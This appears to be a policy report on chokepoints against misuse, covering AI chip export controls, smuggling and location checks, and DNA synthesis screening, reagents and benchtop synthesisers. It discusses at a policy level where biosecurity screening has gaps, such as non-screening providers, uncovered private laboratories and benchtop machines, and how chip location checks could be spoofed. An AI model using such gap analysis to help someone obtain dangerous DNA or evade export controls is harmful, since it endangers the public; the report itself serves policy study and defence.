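Outsiders can spot a large cluster by its purchases and power use, as Sastry and colleagues argued, but a small one is much harder to find. By their figures, an H100 adds about 1.25 kilowatts to a data centre's power demand before cooling, so 750 of them draw less than a megawatt, about as much as a modest factory. An eight-chip server fits in the back of a van, and a single memory stack is about the size of a fingernail.

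Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the center inferred it from reported cases and other indirect evidence, and it leaves open whether smuggling seriously weakened the controls or was only a nuisance.

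Court cases give only a minimum figure for chip smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by relabelling them and falsifying shipping papers. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 4 per cent of the think tank's median estimate for a single year.

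By the end of October 2026, black-market sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition among them would push these prices down. But the prices don't show how many chips got through, because demand for computing power also rose.

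Governments are trying to track chips more closely. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which officials could compare. If a data centre has imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 4,000, the other 6,000 may be elsewhere or idle, so inspectors would still have to count the chips on site.

### Location checks

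A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. In one design, a server at a known address sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the request must come from a chip no more than about 200 kilometres away. If someone has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply will take at least 26 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

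The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in a device in Singapore that responds in place of the missing chip. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and honest owners may do this for security. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, so the check helps against smuggling but not against renting.

By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that checks a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring such checks for exported AI chips. That requirement could make the chips harder to sell in China, where regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its products, including tracking.

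Without location checks, enforcement relies on paperwork. The November 2026 rule expects suppliers to obtain records of a foreign data centre's customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. Officials can also learn from licence applications, but they have to act on what they learn. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to bring the chips to Chinese buyers.

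### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

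From December to May, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, all either H200s or AMD's comparable MI325Xs. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the ride-hailing company DiDi could buy almost 100,000. If all the approved chips were as fast as the H200, their combined processing speed would equal that of at least 1.7 million Ascend 950s.

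In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told the House committee that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had begun but were minimal. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported the same that month. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. Beijing let in small batches from August, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

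In November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have booked sales of chips that buyers could not import, or the sources may have been wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

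The American government was divided too. BIS approved the H200 licences, but when it released the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split between agencies. Congress wanted tighter controls than either, and Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, published the normally confidential licensing records of his own party's administration.

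American chips remained a chokepoint throughout. No other country could offer China an equal product in quantity, and Washington was able to tighten its rules again within a year. But for most of 2026 the control on H200s held largely because China refused to buy them. If it had accepted them, it could have received most of a million, and no later rule could have taken them back. A country whose government is divided over its controls can therefore still use a strong chokepoint later, at least until the target can replace the input, but the chokepoint has no effect on whatever the country sells in the meantime.

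### Selling or denying

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Every sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei money and customers, and developers who write their software for CANN have less reason to return to CUDA. Kessler defended the H200 sales in similar terms, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Continued sales would also preserve the threat of a later cut-off. Reuters reported, in an article on memory prices, that Chinese chipmakers benefited from the gap American controls left in a $50 billion market, which lends some support to Huang's argument.

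Opponents of selling the chips answer that the United States is trying to limit computing power, and every H200 adds some. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the share that went to companies on the Pentagon's list "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review.

The case for denying China H200s depends largely on whether Chinese companies that buy them buy fewer Chinese chips. They probably don't while memory limits Chinese output, because Chinese chipmakers can sell all they produce and even ration supply. Imports then add to China's total stock of chips, which favours denial. This could change once CXMT makes HBM in volume and Chinese chipmakers have to compete for orders.

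Beijing's policy also weakens the case for selling American chips to China. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. China would then buy American chips where its own were weakest and keep the rest of the market for domestic firms. A buyer that limits its purchases this way is unlikely to become dependent. The companies might choose differently, as their orders for 3 million weaker Nvidia cards suggest, but so far the government has made these decisions.

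Denying chips to Chinese customers removes whatever doubts they still had about switching to domestic suppliers. This drawback is smaller than it was in 2022, because Beijing now presses them to switch anyway.

### Small models

A control on chips works against projects that need many of them, but some dangerous projects may need only a few. The table gives the training time for 10²³ operations, an upper limit on the computation used to train the protein model AlphaFold 2, and for 10²⁶, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI. It assumes that each H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the software achieves a third of that in practice.

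| Training computation | 8 chips | 750 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 14 months | 5 days | 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 1,200 years | 13 years | 6 months |

The remote-access limit of about 750 chips is a real obstacle to training a very large model. But the same number of chips could train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 in a working week, and a single server could do so in little more than a year. Using a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

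A government could lower the threshold, but one low enough to catch an eight-chip server would also catch university departments, hospitals and small companies worldwide. Almost all of these buyers would be harmless, so officials would face many false alarms. Chips sold years ago would also be good enough for the work, and export rules cannot recover them.

Controls on chips can still affect the few companies that train large general-purpose models, but they barely hinder a small group that uses a specialised biological model.

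## DNA synthesis providers

Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs physical DNA to make it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from a synthesis provider. Controls on these providers are meant to keep dangerous material from small groups without hindering honest customers.

### What an order reveals

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order carries the instructions for building a living thing. *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology, defines gene synthesis as making physical genes from digital sequence data. A customer sends the sequence as text, and the provider makes the DNA, checks it for errors and ships it. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapies. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210.

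The SARS-CoV-2 genome has about 30,000 bases, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which prompted companies to start guarding against misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. IFP says the project cost $300,000 and that the same material would cost less than $1,000 today. Price alone therefore no longer stops many people from buying it.

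DNA synthesis providers learn who the customer is and which sequence they want from every order. Any seller can check its customers, but the sequence can also show whether a customer wants part of the smallpox virus or a harmless fluorescent protein, whereas a pipette seller can't tell from the product what the buyer will do with it.

Providers that screen compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if an order matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They need both signals because a vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order genes from dangerous viruses. The two signals work much like the independent checks in the base-rate example. The sequence narrows thousands of orders to a few, and the customer's identity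 helps explain those.

Checking a customer costs more than checking a sequence, which free software can do at thousands of bases a second. Someone has to look up the customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. For a new customer's single $70 order, the human check would cost 20 per cent of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

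Providers also have to decide which sequences are dangerous. IFP puts the number of known human pathogens at about 1,400 and considers only a few a serious threat to the public. As of June 2026, no government had published a sufficiently detailed standard, so providers used different databases. An industry consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its classification. Databases of known threats will become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike any in nature, so developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence would do.

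### Concentration

IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. These three shares contribute 1,089 + 625 + 121 = 1,835 to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index by jurisdiction. Other countries together have the remaining 31 per cent, and if none of them has more providers than the EU, the full index is at most about 2,160. The market is therefore slightly above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration. The EU's member states should be counted separately until the EU has a common law on screening, which would reduce the contribution of the three shares and might bring it below 1,800.

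The index counts firms and ignores their sales, so a company with thousands of customers has the same weight as one with a few dozen. An older Institute for Progress report, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, referred to American "market dominance", which may still be true of sales even though China has more firms. A government trying to deprive a state of DNA would care about sales, but the number of firms matters more for stopping a small group, because one order from a small provider may be enough.

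The table shows what share of the 200 providers would screen if every provider in the listed places did.

| Places where all providers screen | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| United States and EU | 36% |
| China and United States | 58% |
| Everywhere except China | 67% |
| China, United States and EU | 69% |
| Everywhere except the United States | 75% |
| Everywhere except the EU | 89% |

IFP's target of 80 per cent requires both China and the United States. Even a bare majority needs China in practice, because without it the United States and the EU would need nearly half of the providers in all the remaining countries to join them.

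Reaching the target does not necessarily require China to pass a law. If every provider outside China screened, about 40 per cent of Chinese providers would also have to, and some already do. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, includes Chinese companies.

China and the United States are rivals in biotechnology, but neither gains if a small group obtains a dangerous virus. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, cites the recent summit between President Trump and President Xi as part of her case for mandatory screening. DNA synthesis would be a weak chokepoint against a state. Neither country could cut off the other, because each has dozens of its own providers.

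### Substitutability and lead time

The sequence fully describes the product, so any competent provider can make the same gene. Switching providers takes little more than opening a new account. The main obstacle is the customer check, which researchers must repeat with each provider. A shared credential would spare honest researchers this repetition and could help providers notice suspicious behaviour that none of them would see alone.

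No single provider is a chokepoint, because a customer it refuses can easily switch to another. If all providers refused, a small group would have few options. Controls on ASML, by contrast, require only one company to refuse.

Substitutes for the whole industry exist but are harder to find, because nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA. IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important point to secure, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that rules on synthetic DNA don't cover other ways of modifying DNA. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are another gap.

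Becoming a provider is difficult mainly because errors accumulate with length. If a process adds each base correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the copies of a 1,000-base gene will be free of errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.5 per cent accuracy, fewer than 1 in 100 will be. These figures are illustrative, and providers also remove faulty copies, but making gene-length DNA still takes good chemistry and quality control. IFP doubts that anyone could easily replicate a commercial service at home.

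The barrier is much lower for a company, since about 200 firms have overcome it. New firms make the market less concentrated, but this harms screening less if they screen from the start. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* proposes a shared screening system partly so that new companies can enter the market without developing their own.

The lead time that matters for a small group may also shrink as techniques improve. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of recent advances, screening gene-length orders is no longer a sufficient safeguard on its own. They want to extend screening to shorter DNA, which up to five times as many companies make. They say they might give screening a lower priority if it proves less robust than they had hoped.

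### Observability and the search for a chokepoint

Providers see each order before they make the DNA, so they have a better chance to intervene than AI chip makers, who usually learn little about a buyer's plans. After delivery, outsiders can hardly track the DNA because laboratories can easily copy it. Screening therefore has to work before the order ships, although records can help investigators later.

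IFP's choice of DNA over other inputs is based on a review that Sentinel Bio, the funder whose staff wrote the guide, did with a biosecurity consultancy and three research contractors. They started from an earlier RAND report and spent several months assessing more than 200 possible points of intervention. They found none as promising as synthetic DNA, although they describe live pathogens as comparably important. The guide explains the choice but does not give scores for the alternatives, so other researchers cannot tell how close the runners-up came.

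Joshua Monrad, who co-wrote the guide, co-founded Sentinel Bio and advises the OpenAI Foundation on biosecurity, according to the Institute for Progress. Although the funder has an interest in the result, the case for using the sequence as a signal is strong, because no other common laboratory purchase describes in such detail what the buyer wants to make.

### How much coverage is enough

In 2025, Sentinel Bio and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande modeled how much protection screening offers. Their model is a Markov chain, in which a person moves between situations with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation.

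A malicious buyer may give up or be arrested before ordering anything. Otherwise, the buyer can get the DNA by identifying a provider that does not screen, by picking one by chance, or by ordering from a provider whose screening fails. A provider that catches the order may report the buyer to the police. A buyer who is refused but neither arrested nor discouraged can try again.

The modellers varied coverage (the share of providers that screen), effectiveness (how reliably screening catches a dangerous order), and the chances of deterrence and arrest. They found that patchy screening gives almost no protection, and that raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent hardly helps. Protection improves rapidly above 50 to 60 per cent. The 80 per cent target is a round number, and IFP says nothing special happens at that point.

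A simplified version shows where this pattern comes from. Let c be coverage and e effectiveness. If the buyer chooses a provider at random, a screening provider stops the order with probability ce. Let q be the probability that a refusal ends the attempt for good. The buyer then eventually succeeds with probability

P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − q))

The numerator is the chance of success on a single order, and the denominator accounts for repeated attempts. The table assumes that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and that half of all refusals end the attempt. These values are invented, and the formula leaves out anyone deterred before the first order.

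| Coverage | Buyer succeeds, choosing at random | Buyer succeeds, identifying a non-screening provider half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% |
| 90% | 32% | 75% |

Each additional provider that screens does more good when few alternatives are left, because a buyer who tries again will probably be refused again. Going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage cuts 5 percentage points from the chance that a buyer choosing providers at random will succeed, while going from 80 to 90 per cent cuts 12. Coverage is much less useful if buyers can tell who screens or if screening is poor. If providers that screen catch only half of the dangerous orders, a buyer choosing at random still succeeds 75 per cent of the time at 80 per cent coverage.

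IFP writes that only a small risk remains at 80 or 90 per cent coverage. In the simplified model, the risk at 80 per cent is still large, so IFP's conclusion must depend heavily on how many people it expects to be deterred or arrested. Those probabilities are hard to estimate because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Sentinel Bio shares its model on request but has not published it.

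### The weakest link

Gammack, an executive at a DNA synthesis company, argues that voluntary cooperation cannot protect an industry in which one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Competition makes this worse, because a provider that skips the checks has lower costs and may win the order. On this view, even if 95 per cent of 200 providers were covered, a determined buyer could still order from one of the other ten.

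IFP answers that this objection considers only whether a provider blocks the order. Screening also deters people from trying and gives the police a chance to find those who do. A buyer who does not know which providers screen risks an investigation with every order and may decide not to place one.

IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars were equipped.

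The comparison is imperfect because a professional thief steals many cars, while someone seeking DNA may need only one delivery. If 2 per cent of cars carry a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one that does (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only 2 per cent of providers screened, a buyer placing one order would face a 2 per cent risk of being screened. IFP's model implies that so little screening would be nearly useless. The example therefore supports keeping buyers uncertain about who screens, but it does not show that low coverage is enough.

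The deterrence reply is more convincing at high coverage. With 80 per cent coverage and 90 per cent effectiveness, a first order has a 72 per cent chance of being caught, which should worry anyone who fears arrest. Deterrence also requires providers to report the orders they refuse and police to follow up. It does little against people who do not mind being caught, so the weakest-link objection still partly holds.

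Keeping buyers unsure which providers screen is also hard. A public list of screening providers would bring them customers, but it would also show malicious buyers which providers to avoid. IFP therefore prefers national mandates, under which a buyer has to assume that any provider in the country may screen.

IFP advocates mandatory screening. It argues mainly that providers pay for screening while society gets nearly all the benefit, so voluntary adoption will stall at a level that achieves little. Several tests since 2023, some unpublished, have found gaps in screening across the industry. IFP also cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK would save £3.50, with a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The savings come from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely an attack is.

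Mandatory screening has wide support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting it, which the foundation helped to organise. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did leaders of American DNA synthesis companies. Established providers that already screen would benefit from a rule that imposes the same cost on their competitors, but this does not make the rule bad.

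### Screening laws

The United States relied on voluntary guidance for many years. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which encouraged providers to screen. Recipients of federal research money were to buy only from providers that did, and providers declared their own compliance. In May 2025, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

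The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

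The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to start screening. A future administration could also change the policy.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

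A law could cover every buyer. Two bipartisan bills are pending in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules there, though Gammack thinks differing state laws would be hard to administer.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would control a list of sensitive sequences and require suppliers to keep them traceable. EESC (2026), an opinion by the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee, recommends also licensing the end users, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, health ministers first debated the regulation on 16 June 2026. Both the ministers and the European Parliament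 still have to approve it before it becomes law.

The UK named mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 Biological Security Strategy. New Zealand's government has introduced legislation on screening. China has had a general biosecurity law since 2021, and its leading providers have taken voluntary steps to improve their screening.

American rules may also influence providers in countries without a mandate. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, even without a treaty. IFP knows of at least one German provider that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This is a single case, but it occurred under the weaker 2024 framework.

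The same incentive could work on Chinese providers, but only while they can hope to sell to Americans, and the American government is making that harder. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is due to publish a list of biotechnology "companies of concern" by 18 December 2026 under the BIOSECURE Act, and that the Treasury has proposed barring certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. A Chinese provider that loses its American customers has no commercial reason to meet American screening standards, and the 80 per cent target cannot be met without Chinese providers.

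## Laboratory reagents and benchtop DNA synthesisers

A laboratory that orders DNA also needs reagents, the chemicals and biological materials it uses up in its work. Reagents include enzymes, which are proteins that speed up reactions such as copying DNA, and nucleotides, which are the building blocks of DNA. They also include culture media, which feed bacteria and other cells, and kits, which combine several reagents for one task. Hospitals use reagents to test for infections, food companies use them to check for contamination, and schools use them to teach, so almost every order is harmless.

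### Ordinary reagents

A company can dominate the market for a reagent without having power over its buyers. Suppose one company sold 80 per cent of the world's ready-made culture medium. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 6,400, more than three times the American threshold for high concentration. But laboratories buy ready-made medium mainly for convenience and could easily make their own, as IFP's example of home-made broth shows. To measure the company's power, the index would have to cover everything a laboratory could use instead, and the company's share of that wider market would be much smaller.

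Replacements are also quick to make. A laboratory uses small amounts and can put up with a high price or a less convenient product, so a small producer can supply it. South Korean chipmakers, by contrast, were vulnerable to Japan's 2019 controls because they needed very pure chemicals by the tonne. Some specialised enzymes have a single seller, but another enzyme or method will often do the same job more slowly.

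A reagent seller has no DNA sequence to screen, so it can only screen the customer. When malicious orders are rare, a single customer check produces far too many false alarms. A government also could not block sales to all foreign customers, as it can with EUV machines, because that would cut off hospitals.

### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group is an informal forum in which governments agree on lists of goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It was formed in 1985, and its members are the European Union and 42 countries, which do not include China. Members write the lists into their own export laws and decide on each licence themselves. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, they should refuse a licence if they fear that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. The Australia Group (2026) reports that many non-members use the lists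 too. Albania and Montenegro formally adopted them in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

The Australia Group's lists take effect only when governments change their laws, which can be slow. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added software for DNA synthesisers to the American controls five months after the Group discussed it (*Commerce Control List*, 2021). It took at least a year to bring in decisions from 2023 (*Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024).

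One Australia Group list names pathogens and toxins. In 2022, the Group added four marine toxins to it and removed cholera toxin, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). The controls also cover genes specific to a listed virus, so an exporter may need a licence for a piece of DNA because of its sequence.

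The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) has eleven entries, including high-containment laboratories, large fermenters, freeze-dryers and chambers for testing aerosols. Most entries set a minimum size or performance, so a customs officer can tell a controlled machine from an ordinary one. For some items below these limits, such as small fermenters, the experts propose only that governments alert industry, for example to several orders that add up to a large capacity.

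The equipment list contains no culture medium, enzyme, nucleotide or kit. The Group does not explain why there, but the likely reason is that governments think they can control durable, specialised goods with few buyers, but not everyday supplies. The Group does list some filter cartridges that manufacturers design for controlled filtration equipment, so a consumable can be specific enough to list if it fits only one kind of controlled machine.

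The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* has included DNA synthesisers since 2017. The 2022 version covered machines designed to make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent. The 2025 version lowers the length threshold to 500 bases and drops the error-rate condition, so it also covers less accurate machines.

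### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers are harder to assess than reagents or other equipment, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without sending the sequence to a provider. They have existed for decades, and the older machines use a chemical method that involves toxic solvents and needs skilled technicians. Newer ones use enzymes in water, which makes them easier to run.

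The most recent inventory, Rossa's *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2026), covers nine companies, seven of which sell or are developing machines.

| Kind of machine | Companies | Longest DNA | Reagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chemical machines | 2 | about 200 bases | Open to several suppliers |
| Small chemical machines with sealed cartridges | 1 | 50 bases | Maker's own |
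| Enzymatic machines | 1 | 120 to 165 bases | Maker's own |
| Machines for gene-length DNA | 3 (1 already selling) | thousands of bases, by the makers' account | Maker's own |

Rossa's inventory is a short hackathon paper compiled with the help of AI tools, and it gives the number of device families as eleven in one place and twelve in another. It does not cover Asian makers systematically, although several Chinese companies are active in the field. The makers in an earlier survey were all in the United States, Britain and France, which belong to the Australia Group. Their governments might be able to control the most capable machines today, but a Chinese maker could end that control.

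No machine in Rossa's inventory has a maximum length between 500 and 1,500 bases, so the lower threshold in the 2025 list seems to cover no additional machines from this inventory. It mainly serves to cover future machines.

Errors limit the length of DNA that benchtop synthesisers can make, as they do for providers. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023), in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, an NTI report based on more than 30 expert interviews, put the accuracy of the chemical method at 99.2 to 99.7 per cent. If that is the chance of adding each base correctly, 20 to 55 per cent of 200-base strands would contain no errors (0.992²⁰⁰ and 0.997²⁰⁰), but hardly any 5,000-base strands would be error-free. Makers of long DNA therefore join shorter pieces and check the result, and part of that work still needs trained people.

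Carter and colleagues thought it very likely that benchtop synthesisers would reliably make DNA 5,000 to 7,000 bases long by 2028, and possible that they would reach 10,000 by 2033. They did not expect full automation beyond that length within ten years. Most viral genomes are longer. The experts stressed that someone with the right DNA would still face serious technical obstacles. Most thought that widespread use of the machines would nonetheless make misuse meaningfully easier, but a few concluded that it would change little, because anyone able to overcome those obstacles could already get the DNA.

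Benchtop synthesisers have developed more slowly than some makers hoped. In 2023, one company expected to sell a machine by the end of the year that would both make short DNA strands and join them into genes. At the end of 2024, IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) still described that combination as a plan. The company's existing machine joined pieces that customers ordered from it, so the company saw what they were making.

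IFP also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters expected the first machine able to make 5,000 bases in September 2028. They expected the cheapest such machine to cost about $190,000 in 2030, and about 54 to have been sold worldwide by then. They were very unsure about demand, with a middle range of 11 to 172 sales.

Most laboratories have little financial reason to buy a benchtop synthesiser. A $190,000 machine costs as much as roughly 900 to 2,700 gene-length orders at $70 to $210 each, and its owner also has to buy reagents. DNA providers already sell near or below cost, and they can adopt the same new methods as the machine makers. The machines' main attractions are speed, since the DNA does not have to be shipped, and secrecy for companies that do not want to share their sequences. Cheaper machines could change this, but Carter and colleagues' experts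 expected well-funded laboratories to remain the main users for the foreseeable future.

### Checks on buyers and sequences

A small market makes it easier to check customers. If only a few dozen capable machines exist, a government could keep a list of them by hand. A careful check of a machine's buyer would add less than 1 per cent to a price of $190,000 even if it cost $1,400, a hundred times as much as the $14 manual check of a DNA customer.

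The buyer may not keep the machine, however. In late 2021, one maker found that distributors and resellers had passed some of its products to embargoed countries, possibly in breach of US law. A single check at the time of sale also gives the seller no information about later users or what they make.

Screening sequences inside the machine would help with this. Carter and colleagues found that makers of two newer systems needed access to customers' sequences anyway and could screen them before the machine started. Makers of older machines cannot see what their customers produce. In *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 interview study of the industry, two new benchtop companies said they were considering sending every sequence to their own servers for screening. The study does not show that all new machines screen.

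Some customers want machines with no internet connection. Such a machine can store its own list of dangerous sequences, but the list goes out of date, and nobody learns of refused requests. IFP describes a compromise in which the user submits the sequence to a screening server from another computer. If the server approves the sequence, it issues a digital certificate for that sequence alone, which the user carries to the machine on a small hardware device. The machine makes nothing without a certificate. The screening service SecureDNA has already built this for benchtop devices. This method is less private than using a machine that shares nothing, but the machine can stay offline.

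Regulation of benchtop synthesisers is catching up slowly. In 2023, the US government extended its voluntary screening guidance to makers of the machines, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that export controls were the only rules that applied consistently to them. Export controls do not cover domestic sales.

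The American policy of November 2026 also covers purchases of benchtop machines, but it leaves out privately funded laboratories. These laboratories do an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a bill pending in the U.S. Senate, would close much of this gap. It would require anyone who sells synthesisers to people in the United States, including resellers, to screen customers and sequences. Officials would test compliance at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe $750,000 in damages. The bill does not explicitly mention reagents or cartridges.

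### Proprietary consumables

When a synthesiser works only with its maker's own supplies, the maker controls the supplies as well as the machine. Some synthesiser companies plan a business like that of printer makers, who can sell ink for years after selling the printer. The market for each such machine's supplies has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, the maximum, however many companies make synthesisers.

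The companies interviewed for *Screening State of Play* called this a "closed-loop system". It lets the maker reconsider a customer with each delivery, much as a cloud company can cut off a user but a chip seller cannot. It also helps with machines the maker has lost track of. Suppose 100 machines are in use, and each year 2 per cent of them pass to unknown owners through theft or resale. After ten years, about 18 will be in unknown hands (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the maker refuses to supply unknown owners, these machines will stop working when their supplies run out.

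Makers also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a lock against unauthorised users also blocks competitors' supplies. According to Rossa, all three machines for gene-length DNA already depend on their makers' own cartridges, kits or chips, although for one of them this is an inference. Rossa also lists reagent-only products that run on general-purpose laboratory equipment. A control on synthesisers does not cover these, so controlling the reagents may be the only option.

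One argument against relying on consumables as a chokepoint is that the same four building blocks go into harmless and dangerous genes, so the manufacturer learns how much DNA a customer produces but not which DNA. Checks on supplies can therefore support sequence screening but cannot replace it. They are also better suited to stopping continued use than to preventing a single misuse, because a new machine may arrive with enough supplies for its first run.

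The lock may also be weaker than it looks. Rossa found no maker of a gene-length machine that publicly documents a technical means of rejecting other companies' supplies. Makers may have protections they do not advertise, but a patent or contract alone would deter rival companies more than someone who already intends to break the law. *Screening State of Play* leaves open whether a closed system would prevent anyone from making dangerous sequences.

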